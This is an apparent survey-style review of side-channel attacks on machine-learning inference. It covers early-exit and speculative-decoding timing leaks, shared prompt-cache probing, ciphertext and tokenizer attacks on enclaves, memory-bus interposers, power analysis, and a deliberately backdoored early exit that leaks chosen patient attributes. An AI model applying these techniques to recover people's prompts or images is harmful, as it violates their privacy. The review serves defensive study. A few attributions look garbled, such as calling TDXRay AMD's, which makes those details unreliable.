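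The guarantee weakens with each decision because the limit multiplies, reaching 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, after ten decisions. In practice, the rule reduces α by a tenth whenever two consecutive predictions match. After 20 identical predictions, α has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the exit probabilities are 53% and 47%. The rule also caps the number of exits in each short window, though the proof covers a version without these caps.

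| Exit rule | Attack accuracy relative to random exits | Gain in the network's accuracy over random exits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.85 times | 2.30 points | None |
| Per-Class Exiting | 1.12 times | 1.99 points | None |
| Confidence-Guided Randomness | 1.02 times | 0.57 points | Limit that grows with the number of decisions |

The randomized rule reduces the attack to roughly the level of guessing, but it keeps only a quarter of the accuracy that confidence-based exits gain over random ones. A clinic would have to decide whether the lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy matter more than hiding the diagnoses.

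### Adaptive compression and chains of devices

Compression that adapts to the input should leak in a similar way. If features from a smooth mole compress to 40 kilobytes and those from a ragged one to 70, the encrypted messages will have visibly different sizes. The designer could pad every message to the largest size, which wastes the bandwidth that compression saved, or round sizes up to a few fixed steps. With two possible sizes, the size of each message reveals at most one bit, though the leaked information adds up over repeated messages, as it does with early exits.

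No one seems to have published measurements of this leak in split inference. The closest work is a 2022 study by Kannan and Hoffmann of sensors that adapt how often they take readings and can therefore leak information about what they measure.

There also appear to be no published measurements of timing or size leaks from a single model split across several edge machines, such as the clinic's camera controller, tablet and small server. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the closest experiment, with teams of AI agents, but each agent called a complete remote model, and the eavesdropper couldn't see the traffic between agents.

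A simulation suggests that longer chains would leak more. On four tasks, Kannan and colleagues' attack was 2.20 times as accurate as guessing against networks with two exits, 2.53 times with three and 2.79 times with four. They did not consider this attack practical, because their eavesdropper saw only whether the sensor contacted the server. If each device in a chain had an exit, an eavesdropper who could observe every hop would see how far each input travelled.

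### Response times and moles

Early exits also leak information when the whole network runs on one server, because inputs that exit early get faster replies. In one example from *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024), a fast reply from a network with three exits meant that a photographed skin mole was much more likely to be benign.

The attacker is another customer of the app who can watch the victim's encrypted traffic. They submit their own labelled photographs, record the response times, and train a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, to predict a photograph's label from its response time. Across six kinds of network whose computation varies with the input, this made the attacker up to 9.89 times as likely to infer a private attribute correctly.

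The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression or decision trees in early tests, though even a simple rule would detect a pattern like "fast means benign". The experiment assumes that the attacker and victim share a network and that the server handles requests one at a time. Differences between inputs would probably be harder to detect on a busy service that processes requests in batches.

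### Exits that the supplier controls

The leaks described so far were accidents of training. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) created one deliberately. Suppose the hospital that rents an enclave also gets its image classifier from the cloud company. The company can't see the photographs or the results, but it can time each request. It trains the network to use one particular exit for photographs with a property the company has chosen.

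The property doesn't have to relate to the network's task. Suppose the company wants to identify elderly patients:

- At the chosen exit, it trains the network to be confident about elderly patients and unsure about everyone else. It does this by softening the training labels. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.6, the target for the correct class falls from 100% to 40%, and the other nine classes share the remaining 60%. A network that learns this rarely reaches the 90% needed to exit.
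- At all earlier exits, it does the opposite, so that elderly patients don't leave too soon.
- An extra term in the training objective widens the gap by rewarding low uncertainty for one group and high uncertainty for the other.

Tian and colleagues tested ten properties on photographs of objects, faces and breast tissue. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline. The baselines used the exits of an untampered network, so the gap measures how much the manipulation added. The manipulated networks lost at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on their real task, and most kept nearly all their speed, so the hospital might not notice the manipulation.

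For white men in a face-recognition task, precision was 96% and recall was 79%. For two subtypes of breast tumour, F1 was only 0.47 and 0.57, and the network became noticeably slower. The properties were fairly common, appearing in 7% to 19% of the images. At the same error rates, precision for white men would have fallen from 96% to about 61% if they had made up 1% of the photographs instead of 14.5%.

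Once the network is running, the company needs no learned attack model, because the learning has already happened inside the victim's network. The company compares each response time with the usual times for each exit and assumes that every input leaving at the chosen exit has the property. Tian and colleagues identified the exit correctly more than 99% of the time on a graphics card. Inside an Intel SGX enclave, they did so more than 99.8% of the time, because the processor ran more slowly there and the exits were further apart in time.

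A hospital is still exposed if it takes only the main network from the company and adds its own exits. The company can't know where the exits will be, so it manipulates the last 40% of the layers. F1 stayed above 0.59 for both properties the researchers tested this way.

The researchers tried two defences, letting inputs the network was confident about exit early only some of the time and adding random dummy computation after each exit. Both weakened the attack but also reduced the speed gain from early exits. They suggest retraining the network on trusted data, but have not tested this.

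A similar threat exists when several organisations train a network together. Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) showed in *FedLeaks* that one participant can plant a timing leak in the shared network, and that the usual defences then reduce accuracy or speed so much that the network becomes impractical.

### Equal running times and GATEBLEED

A more obvious defence is to pad short runs with dummy instructions so that every input takes equally long. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found a leak that padding does not prevent. Recent Intel server processors include AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices. To save power, the processor shuts down parts of the unit in stages when it is idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 clock cycles.

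The attacker runs a program on the same processor core as the victim's network and times their own matrix multiplication. If it runs quickly, the processor's matrix unit was already powered up, so the network had probably used it recently, whereas a slow run means the network had probably exited early. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026) lists padding with dummy instructions among the defences that the attack bypasses. Dummy instructions would hide the exit only if they kept the matrix unit powered up.

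Kalyanapu and colleagues detected early exits in an image classifier with 99.72% accuracy. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, they identified the chosen sub-network every time. The timing difference was visible even when the matrix unit ran inside an SGX enclave. An attacker without access to the same core can't use this method directly, so it is mainly a threat on rented machines.

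Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. The researchers think the most practical defense is to power off the unit whenever the processor switches between programs, which raises power consumption by 2% to 12%.

### Drafted tokens in language models

A language model's speed can depend on the text it generates even if every token passes through every layer. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and continues from there. If the medical app is writing a stock warning to see a doctor, the small model may predict every token correctly, but it may predict none of the tokens in an unusual drug name. An eavesdropper would then see the warning arrive faster than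 the drug name.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used only the delays between packets. They recorded about 100 answers to each of two known prompts, then matched a new recording to whichever set it resembled more. If one prompt always gets faster answers, comparing the average delay with a threshold is enough. Otherwise, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the delays. They requested exactly 150 tokens each time so that the answers could not be told apart by length.

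Carlini and Nasr's attack distinguished the two prompts almost perfectly for every method they tested. On open systems, it also identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. When they controlled part of the prompt, they also recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers on open systems.

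In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens accepted in each round, which an eavesdropper can infer from packet sizes. They used these counts to try to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, and tested four ways of producing drafts. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

| Drafting method | Accuracy with less random answers (temperature 0.3) | Accuracy with more random answers (temperature 1.0) |
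|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

This was a closed-world test, and a real patient could ask any of far more than 50 questions. Still, the differences between methods suggest that the choice of drafting method matters about as much as the randomness of the answers. Some systems draft from a stored collection of text, which might be confidential. Wei and colleagues extracted such text at more than 25 tokens per second.

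Proposed defenses include padding the packets or combining the tokens from several rounds. Padding alone hides the number of accepted tokens but not the pause before each round, a weakness Zhang and colleagues also found in DeepSeek's chatbot.

### The length of the answer

A service can avoid these patterns by sending the answer only when it is complete, but the wait still depends on the number of tokens. If the app generates 50 tokens per second and writes 40 tokens about a harmless mole and 400 about a suspicious one, the replies take 0.8 and 8 seconds, so an observer can tell them apart with a threshold of four seconds.

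McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which the attacker estimates the number of tokens in a response from the total response time. The number of tokens in a translation depends on the target language, and a model asked to classify something may write longer explanations for some classes than for others. Padding the text of the reply does not help unless the server also delays short answers.

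### Shared prompt caches

A cache attack needs no access to the victim's traffic. Before a language model answers, it computes a set of numbers for every token in the prompt. Servers keep these numbers and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which shortens the wait for the first token. An attacker who is another customer can guess the start of someone's prompt, submit it and see whether the answer begins unusually quickly.

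*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why this works across customers. The server divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and gives each block a key computed from its tokens and the previous block's key. The key doesn't depend on who sent the prompt, so anyone with the same opening text gets the same stored numbers.

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how the text is divided into blocks. Suppose the medical app puts each patient's details into a standard template, and the attacker knows everything except the age, which has 100 possible values, and the condition, which has 50. If both fall in the same block, the attacker may need 5,000 guesses. If the age completes one block and the condition completes the next, the attacker can confirm the age first and needs at most 150 guesses in total. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker gets only one clean measurement of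 it until the server discards the stored numbers.

The attacker learns only whether the cache held the text, so a threshold on the time to the first token is enough. *CachePrune* (2026) models the attack as a series of yes-or-no answers. Learned models help the attacker guess the text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found sensitive content in 19% to 27% of prompts in collections of real conversations, and a language model could recover the hidden details in up to 52.5% of prompts that contained secrets.

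The signal's strength depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the server is. With a short prompt on a small model, the cache may save too little time for the attacker to notice. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) is about how the attack becomes unreliable when many requests compete for the server.

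The safest defence is to stop sharing stored prompts between customers, but the server then has to reprocess text that many customers have in common, such as the app's standard instructions. *CachePrune* keeps sharing the parts that contain nothing sensitive, which works only if the system can identify the sensitive parts. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared and delays the first token when a prompt is already stored, so that it arrives as late as it would for a new prompt. In tests on 500 samples and three models, this reduced the attack to nearly random guessing. The processor still avoids the repeated work and can serve other requests during the delay, but customers no longer get a faster reply when their prompt is in the cache.

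## Reconstructing inputs from encrypted enclave memory

A customer who times replies sees only what leaves the server, but the server's operator can also watch its memory. Even if the hospital runs its mole classifier in an enclave, the operator can see when the encrypted contents change and find out which addresses the program uses. Researchers have recovered images from the changing contents and nearly complete prompts from the addresses.

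### Encryption without counters

A processor could hide repeated values as TLS does, by mixing a fresh number into each encryption, such as a count of the writes to each block. But it would have to store the counts and protect them from tampering. With an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, a server with 1 terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes for counters. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers avoided repeated ciphertexts but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up this protection on servers to reach 1 terabyte.

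Another way to hide repeats is chaining, in which the encryption of each block depends on the block before it. But a change to one block would then force the processor to encrypt every later block again, which is far too slow for a program that jumps around in memory. Large enclaves therefore encrypt each 16-byte block separately and without a counter. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CipherSteal*, give the formula as

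c = E(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P)

where m is the block's content, c is the ciphertext, E is AES encryption under the enclave's key, P is the block's physical address and T(P) is a mask that the processor calculates from that address. The mask makes the same value look different at different addresses. At a single address, however, the same value always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program writes five values, one after another, to a block that starts at zero:

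| Step | Value in the block | Ciphertext the operator sees | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | A | |
| Write 1 | 0 | A | The value didn't change |
| Write 2 | 7 | B | The value changed |
| Write 3 | 7 | B | The value didn't change |
| Write 4 | 3 | C | The block holds a third value |
| Write 5 | 0 | A | The original value is back |

The operator can't decrypt A, B or C, but can guess that A stands for zero because programs often fill new memory with zeros. This ciphertext side channel affects AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX, Arm's CCA and the server version of Intel's SGX. SEV-SNP and TDX enclose a whole virtual machine, while SGX encloses a single program.

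The first attacks of this kind, starting in 2021, recovered cryptographic keys. If a program copies a key into one location bit by bit, each bit either changes the ciphertext or leaves it unchanged, so the operator can read the key from the sequence of changes. This works even against carefully written cryptographic code that takes the same time and uses the same addresses for every key, because the leak comes from the values being written.

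### From zeros to a photograph

A neural network performs the same operations at the same addresses for every input, unless it uses a shortcut such as an early exit. Yuan and colleagues showed that the values the network writes can still reveal an input photograph.

The main cause is the activation function that follows most layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The program usually writes the results to memory that already holds zeros, so the ciphertext changes only when the number is positive. Each write gives the operator one bit, indicating whether a particular detector in the network responded to a particular part of the photograph.

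Suppose one layer of the mole classifier produces 128 grids of 28 × 28 numbers. The operator gets up to 100,352 bits from it, or about 12.5 kilobytes. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so these bits alone can't determine every pixel. But most of the missing detail is predictable, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and photographs of moles resemble one another.

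The software that runs the network affects how much leaks. Yuan and colleagues tested two compilers, which turn a network into a standalone program, and two frameworks, which run it step by step. Nearly every layer leaked in programs from the Glow compiler. The TVM compiler merges ReLU with the preceding calculation, which removes many of the repeated zeros, but the program later copies those zeros into other empty memory, where they leak. PyTorch and TensorFlow leaked less, partly because they spread work across processor threads in an unpredictable order, which adds noise.

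CipherSteal needs profiling. The operator submits photographs of their own to the hospital's classifier and records, for every write at every monitored address, a 1 if the ciphertext changed and a 0 if it didn't. The operator then trains three networks:

- The first takes a trace and outputs an image. Its training target is the original photograph, but the trace lacks the fine detail, so what comes out is a coarse, blurred version.
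- The second takes a sharp photograph and predicts the coarse version that the first network would produce from its trace.
- The third is an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of the right kind.

When a patient's photograph arrives, the operator runs the first network on the new trace to get a coarse image. A search then adjusts the generator's input until the second network predicts the same coarse image for the generated picture. The generator supplies the prior in this Bayesian reconstruction.

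Yuan and colleagues argue that learning to remove detail is easier than learning to sharpen coarse images directly, because what gets lost depends mostly on the classifier's task, while the right way to restore it depends on each picture. The operator can also reuse the generator against other classifiers that take the same kind of picture. The first network was enough by itself for handwritten digits, but its output for every other kind of image was usually unrecognizable without the generator.

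### How much CipherSteal recovered

Yuan and colleagues targeted 13 experimental setups built on six network designs, though they describe the setups as 13 networks. Their five datasets contained handwritten digits, faces, chest X-rays, everyday photographs and videos of people moving.

The experiments also covered three levels of attacker knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker had examples of every class that the target network recognizes, but never the victim's own images. With partial knowledge, the attacker had examples of only some classes, such as 7 of 14 chest diseases. With zero knowledge, the attacker had only images of the same general kind, such as X-rays of healthy chests or faces of other people.

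One measure of success was whether the target network gave the recovered image the same label as the original. For faces and everyday photographs, the networks output lists of numbers instead of labels, so the test was whether the recovered image's output was closer to the original's than a random image's output was. Another measure compared each recovered image with 100 candidates from the same class, including the original, and counted how often the original was the most similar. Random guessing would pick the original 1% of the time.

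| Images, and what the attacker had | Same prediction by guessing | Same prediction, Glow | Same prediction, PyTorch | Original ranked first, Glow | Original ranked first, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all ten | 10% | 97.9% | 66.8% | 98.3% | 69.3% |
| Faces, other people's | 50% | 98.3% | 82.4% | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays, 7 of 14 diseases | 7% | 90.1% | 77.1% | 84.5% | 63.9% |
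| Chest X-rays, healthy only | 7% | 78.1% | 68.8% | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Photographs, all 100 classes | 50% | 94.7% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 81.9% |
| Videos, all six actions | 17% | 43.4% | 33.9% | 51.5% | 37.2% |

The ranking test is the stronger evidence, because a generator that ignored the trace and drew a typical chest X-ray would pick out the right original only about once in a hundred attempts. The prediction test is weaker for X-rays, because the 7% figure assumes all diagnoses are equally common. If the network often gives the same answer, an attacker could beat 7% without recovering anything.

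All the results in the table come from emulated traces. To record each write separately, an operator has to interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction. SEV-Step does this on AMD processors, but it relied on an old version of Linux that no longer worked with AMD's current firmware. Yuan and colleagues therefore ran the networks under Intel Pin, a program that logs every memory write, and calculated which ciphertexts would have changed. They report that the two tools gave identical results on programs that SEV-Step could still handle. The emulated traces are still close to the best an attacker could hope for. When the researchers kept only one write in 64, the digit results fell from 97.9% to 83.9% for an early layer and to 60.3% for a late one.

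The other five setups used an image transformer. Single-stepping such a large network was too slow, so the traces came from CipherLeak, an existing tool that logs ciphertexts from AMD enclaves but records only the last write to each memory page. The true original ranked first for about 38% of digits, 26% of chest X-rays and 50% of faces. These rates are far above chance, but the X-ray result is much weaker than the table suggests. The network and the logging tool changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

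The attack takes little computing power to prepare. On one older graphics card, training took about 15 minutes for digits, three hours for most other targets and five hours for everyday photographs. Recovering about 100 images then took less than a second. The attack still worked after an update changed 80% of the target's weights, but a replacement network would require new profiling.

The generator's prior tends to leave out unusual details. Among 500 recovered faces that Yuan and colleagues inspected, the main errors were missing caps and lettering. A face-recognition network makes little use of caps, so the trace carries little information about them, and the generator rarely draws them. With a mole classifier, the trace should carry the most information about the features the network uses for diagnosis, which are also what the patient most wants to hide.

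Enclaves can also protect a network during training. Yuan and colleagues recovered training images in the same way and used them to train a copy of the target network. For the compiled networks, the copy agreed with the target on at least 98% of the digit test images. The copy also helped them alter digits so that the target misread 22% to 38% of them, while an attack without the copy never succeeded.

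They proposed several defences but tested none. Software could keep more intermediate results inside the processor, fill new memory with random values instead of zeros, or add a little noise to each result so that repeats become rare. AMD has acted against the software version of the attack. According to its security notice *SNPeek*, AMD's Zen 5 processors introduced Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the software that manages virtual machines from reading their encrypted memory.

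Yuan and colleagues did not attack text. They argue that recovering a video is harder than recovering a sentence, but the comparison is doubtful, because a video frame with a few wrong pixels is still a good reconstruction, while one wrong word in a medical question can change the diagnosis. Text also leaks more directly.

### Tokens from memory addresses

Encrypting memory doesn't hide which addresses a program reads. Most of a neural network's arithmetic reads the same addresses for every input, but a language model first looks up the patient's words in tables, and the addresses it reads there depend on the words.

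The embedding table holds a list of numbers for each token. If each list has 4,096 two-byte numbers, it fills 8,192 bytes, and the list for token number t starts at address A + 8,192t, where A is the start of the table. An observer who sees this address can calculate t. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, so in this example each token has two pages of its own, and an observer who knew only which page the program touched could still identify the token.

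The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, leaks even earlier. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how this works for byte-pair encoding, the most common method. The tokenizer looks up each character of a word in one table, then checks neighbouring pairs in a second table to see which to merge first. For the word "rash", it might look up r, a, s and h, then the pairs r+a, a+s and s+h. If the next pair it checks is a+sh, then s and h must have merged. The rules are public and always give the same result, so anyone who knows which entries the tokenizer read can replay the process and recover the word.

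*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an attack on Intel's TDX. The operator's software blocks the enclave's access to the pages that hold the tables. When the tokenizer accesses a blocked page, the processor stops the enclave and reports a page fault that identifies the page. The operator then checks the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, to find which 64-byte section of the page the enclave read. One check times a read of the same physical address from outside the enclave, which takes longer if the enclave has a copy in the cache. The software then unblocks the page and waits for the next fault.

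Tokenizers usually arrange their tables differently each time the server starts, but the layout then stays fixed until the next restart. The operator learns the layout by sending their own prompts and noting which addresses are accessed. According to Lee and colleagues, the attack reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals on several families of models. It needs no learned model, because the text can be derived from the addresses by rule.

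All three generations of Intel server processors that Hornetz and colleagues tested were vulnerable. Running the model on a protected graphics card doesn't help, because the main processor tokenizes the input before the card receives anything.

The same kind of leak exists on ordinary shared machines, where another program uses the same processor cache. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the answers of locally run language models, rather than the prompts, from cache traces left when the software turns tokens back into text. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from systems that save work by skipping parts of the model's calculation.

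Images have a similar weak point, and learned models do help attackers exploit it. Yuan and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which one user of a shared machine recovered another's images and videos by monitoring how standard decoding libraries used the cache. A hospital can avoid that leak by having the patient's phone decode the photograph and send the pixels.

### Oblivious memory

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which entry a program is looking up by making every sequence of lookups look the same. In the square-root version, the program shuffles a table of N entries together with √N dummy entries and encrypts the result. It keeps entries it has already fetched in a small holding area, which it reads in full at every lookup. If the entry it needs isn't there, the program reads it from its shuffled position. Otherwise, it reads an unused dummy. Either way, the operator sees one read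 from a new, random-looking position in the shuffled table.

The dummies run out after √N lookups, and the program has to shuffle everything again. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that happens about every 358 lookups, so a long prompt could cause many pauses. Another version arranges the table as a tree and reads a whole path from root to leaf on each lookup, which avoids the long pauses but makes every lookup slow.

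Researchers disagree about the overhead of oblivious tokenization. Hornetz and colleagues built an oblivious tokenizer for a 128,000-token vocabulary and call its overhead acceptable because running the model still takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues put the slowdown of that design at 53 to 369 times. Their own tuned version of a tree-based scheme slowed the tokenizer by about 19 times, which made users wait 3.1 times as long for the first token on average and up to 5.1 times as long. Both judgments can be right, since a delay before the first token matters little to someone waiting for a long answer but a great deal to a service that promises an instant response. Moving the tokenizer onto the graphics card, out of the operator's sight, made it over 600 times slower because graphics cards are inefficient at work that branches differently for each word.

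Lee and colleagues' solution relies on the tokenizer only reading its tables. The server can therefore keep several shuffled copies, use one while reshuffling another, and begin running the model on the first part of a prompt while it tokenizes the rest. On an Intel enclave with an Nvidia H100 card, this barely delayed the first token for prompts of realistic length. The operator can still see the prompt's length.

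A simpler option is to tokenize on the user's device. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Here is a GIFT*, in a system that keeps users' data apart on shared servers. The phone sends encrypted token numbers, and the server's main processor never handles the text. They don't include side channels among the threats their system addresses, but the design still hides the tokenizer's lookups from the operator. The medical app would have to ship the model's vocabulary to every phone and update it whenever the model changed.

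### Three attacks on the memory bus

The attacks described so far run in software on the operator's machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require someone to open the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and carries all traffic between the module and the processor.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | Enclaves affected |
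|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes to other addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current server standard | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

None of these attacks used deep learning. Battering RAM exploits the lack of protection against replay. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts up and then, according to The Hacker News (2025), silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or restore its old contents. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build the board, says it costs under 50 euros.

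TEE.fail, like WireTap before it, builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known values. Signing code often calculates a small table of public values and then picks one entry for each chunk of a secret number. If each chunk has four bits, the table has 16 entries, and 64 choices reveal a 256-bit number. Because the encryption is deterministic, the attackers can record each entry's ciphertext and then recognize which entry the program fetches. Anyone who knows the secret number used in an elliptic-curve signature can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues recovered one of Intel's attestation keys from a single signature this way.

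Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already observed enclaves through the memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), but Chuang and colleagues put the cost of that earlier kind of equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, as a cloud operator already does, to steer the enclave's data onto the memory module with the interposer and to force the data out of the processor's cache. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding did not stop the attack, because it blocks software from reading the ciphertext, while the interposer reads it from the wires. Chuang and colleagues used the method to extract signing keys from a virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor.

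### Forged attestations

The stolen attestation key matters more than any single photograph. The hospital's app uses remote attestation to decide whether to trust a server, and the signature on the server's proof traces back to a key that Intel certified for the processor. An attacker with such a key can sign a proof for a machine that has no working enclave. The app would accept the signature and open a TLS connection that ends in ordinary memory, where the operator can read every photograph without a side channel.

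An attacker could open one server, take its key and use it to vouch for other machines, including the one that serves the hospital, as long as Intel's systems treat the first server's processor as trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines with Intel's highest trust status.

Chuang and colleagues also looked at GPU enclaves. Large models run on GPUs, and recent Nvidia GPUs can encrypt their traffic with the main processor and prove their identity. The researchers could present the proof from a GPU in another computer as their own, though they did not break the encryption. By also forging a proof for the main processor, they passed Nvidia's checks while running workloads with no protection, including a chat interface for a language model.

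### What a GPU enclave protects and costs

The memory of a genuine GPU enclave is harder to observe than that of an enclave on a main processor. Lee, Wang and colleagues treat the card's memory as out of the operator's reach because it sits in the same package as the chip, with no exposed slot for an interposer. A CipherSteal-style attack therefore has no ciphertexts to compare when a network runs entirely on the card. The exposed parts are on the main processor, which tokenizes the prompt, schedules the work and signs the attestation.

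Studies differ widely on how much this protection reduces performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-tuned software lost 1% to 3% of its throughput, and standard software lost 30% to 40%. The protection reduced training throughput on eight cards by 10% to 13%, because the cards encrypt everything they send one another.

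The gap between tuned and standard software comes mainly from how the main processor sends commands to the card. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic token-generation test with about 181 commands per step, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Combining the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times. The arithmetic on the card was almost as fast as without the protection.

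In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger loss on an older Nvidia card, 62.8% when the server processed one request at a time and 35.0% when it processed 64 at once. Their figures resemble Asad and Grunseid's for standard software, and the improvement with larger batches is consistent with a fixed overhead per command. Shi and colleagues report a loss of up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, which needs more exchanges between processor and card. For a hospital with a competent engineering team, performance is probably no longer a reason to avoid GPU enclaves.

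### Physical access and the vendors' replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but they hold that physical attacks fall outside what their enclaves promise. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access. It said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

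Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel's threat model excludes software side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* classed the techniques in their study as known and out of scope, and advised developers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. Cryptographic libraries can follow this advice, but an ordinary tokenizer can't without something like oblivious memory.

Many customers buy enclaves for protection against physical attacks, which the vendors exclude from their guarantees. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, list people with physical access among those the technology keeps out, and they assume in their measurements that it does. Schambach and colleagues include memory probing in their threat model but leave out side channels, although TEE.fail is both. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks where anyone can join with a machine at home if it presents a valid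 attestation, so the person who might attach an interposer owns the server.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% already used enclaves in production and 57% were testing them. Microsoft, Google and Meta are deploying enclaves for language models, and Meta uses them to summarize WhatsApp messages. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned these three companies, along with Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI, about the tokenizer leak.

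As of late 2026, the software attacks have partial remedies, but the deterministic encryption they rely on remains. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Some of its newer server processors offer an integrity mode that, according to Intel, gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect addresses. This mode does not stop an interposer that only observes memory traffic.

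Operators have instead begun to prove where their machines are. Intel says that a platform's owner can show, during attestation, which processors it controls. Several blockchain networks are adding checks that a machine sits in a recognized data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. For the hospital, such a check would rule out a stranger with a stolen key and a machine in a garage. But the hospital would still have to trust the cloud company's staff not to open the server, even though it rented an enclave to avoid having to trust the company.

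## Reconstructing inputs from the emissions of edge devices

The attacks on enclaves require control of a server. When a model runs on a device in a waiting room or a patient's home, an attacker may only need to hold a probe near the device.

A clinic's skin camera has to decrypt each photograph before it can multiply the pixels by its neural network's weights. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) point out in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* that data is exposed during this step, however well it was encrypted before.

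The multiplication itself leaks information about the pixel. A simple multiplier circuit adds one shifted copy of the weight for each 1 in the pixel's binary form. Brightness 127 has seven 1s in binary, while 128 has a single 1, so the darker pixel makes the circuit switch more and draw more current.

The attacker normally gets only one run per photograph, but a neural network uses each input value many times during that run. The first layer of VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, slides 64 filters across the picture, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so every colour value away from the edge is used in 576 multiplications.

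### From silhouettes to colour pictures

The first attacks recovered simple shapes. *I Know What You See* (2018) targeted a network that recognised handwritten digits on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. An attacker who could only measure the chip's power draw could separate the digit from the background and recover its silhouette. If the attacker could also profile the device, they could build templates linking power to pixel values and recover more detail. *Leaky Nets* (2021) recovered inputs from microcontrollers, partly by exploiting software that skips multiplications by zero and so processes black pixels faster.

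An attacker who knows the network's weights can test every possible value of a pixel, much as key-recovery attacks test every possible key byte. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) showed that power and electromagnetic measurements can also reveal the weights. But Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that stealing weights requires control over the device's inputs, which someone spying on another person's photographs usually lacks.

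Power2Picture, published by Huegle and colleagues in 2023, reconstructed whole images instead of working pixel by pixel. They trained a generative network on power traces paired with the images that had produced them, and the network then generated an image from a new trace. The attack did not need the target network's weights, but it needed averaged measurements. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to reproduce on images more complicated than handwritten digits because of mode collapse, in which a generator produces the same few images whatever its input. Three of the Power2Picture researchers have since helped apply the approach to a commercial chip. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, reconstructed images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small processor for running neural networks.

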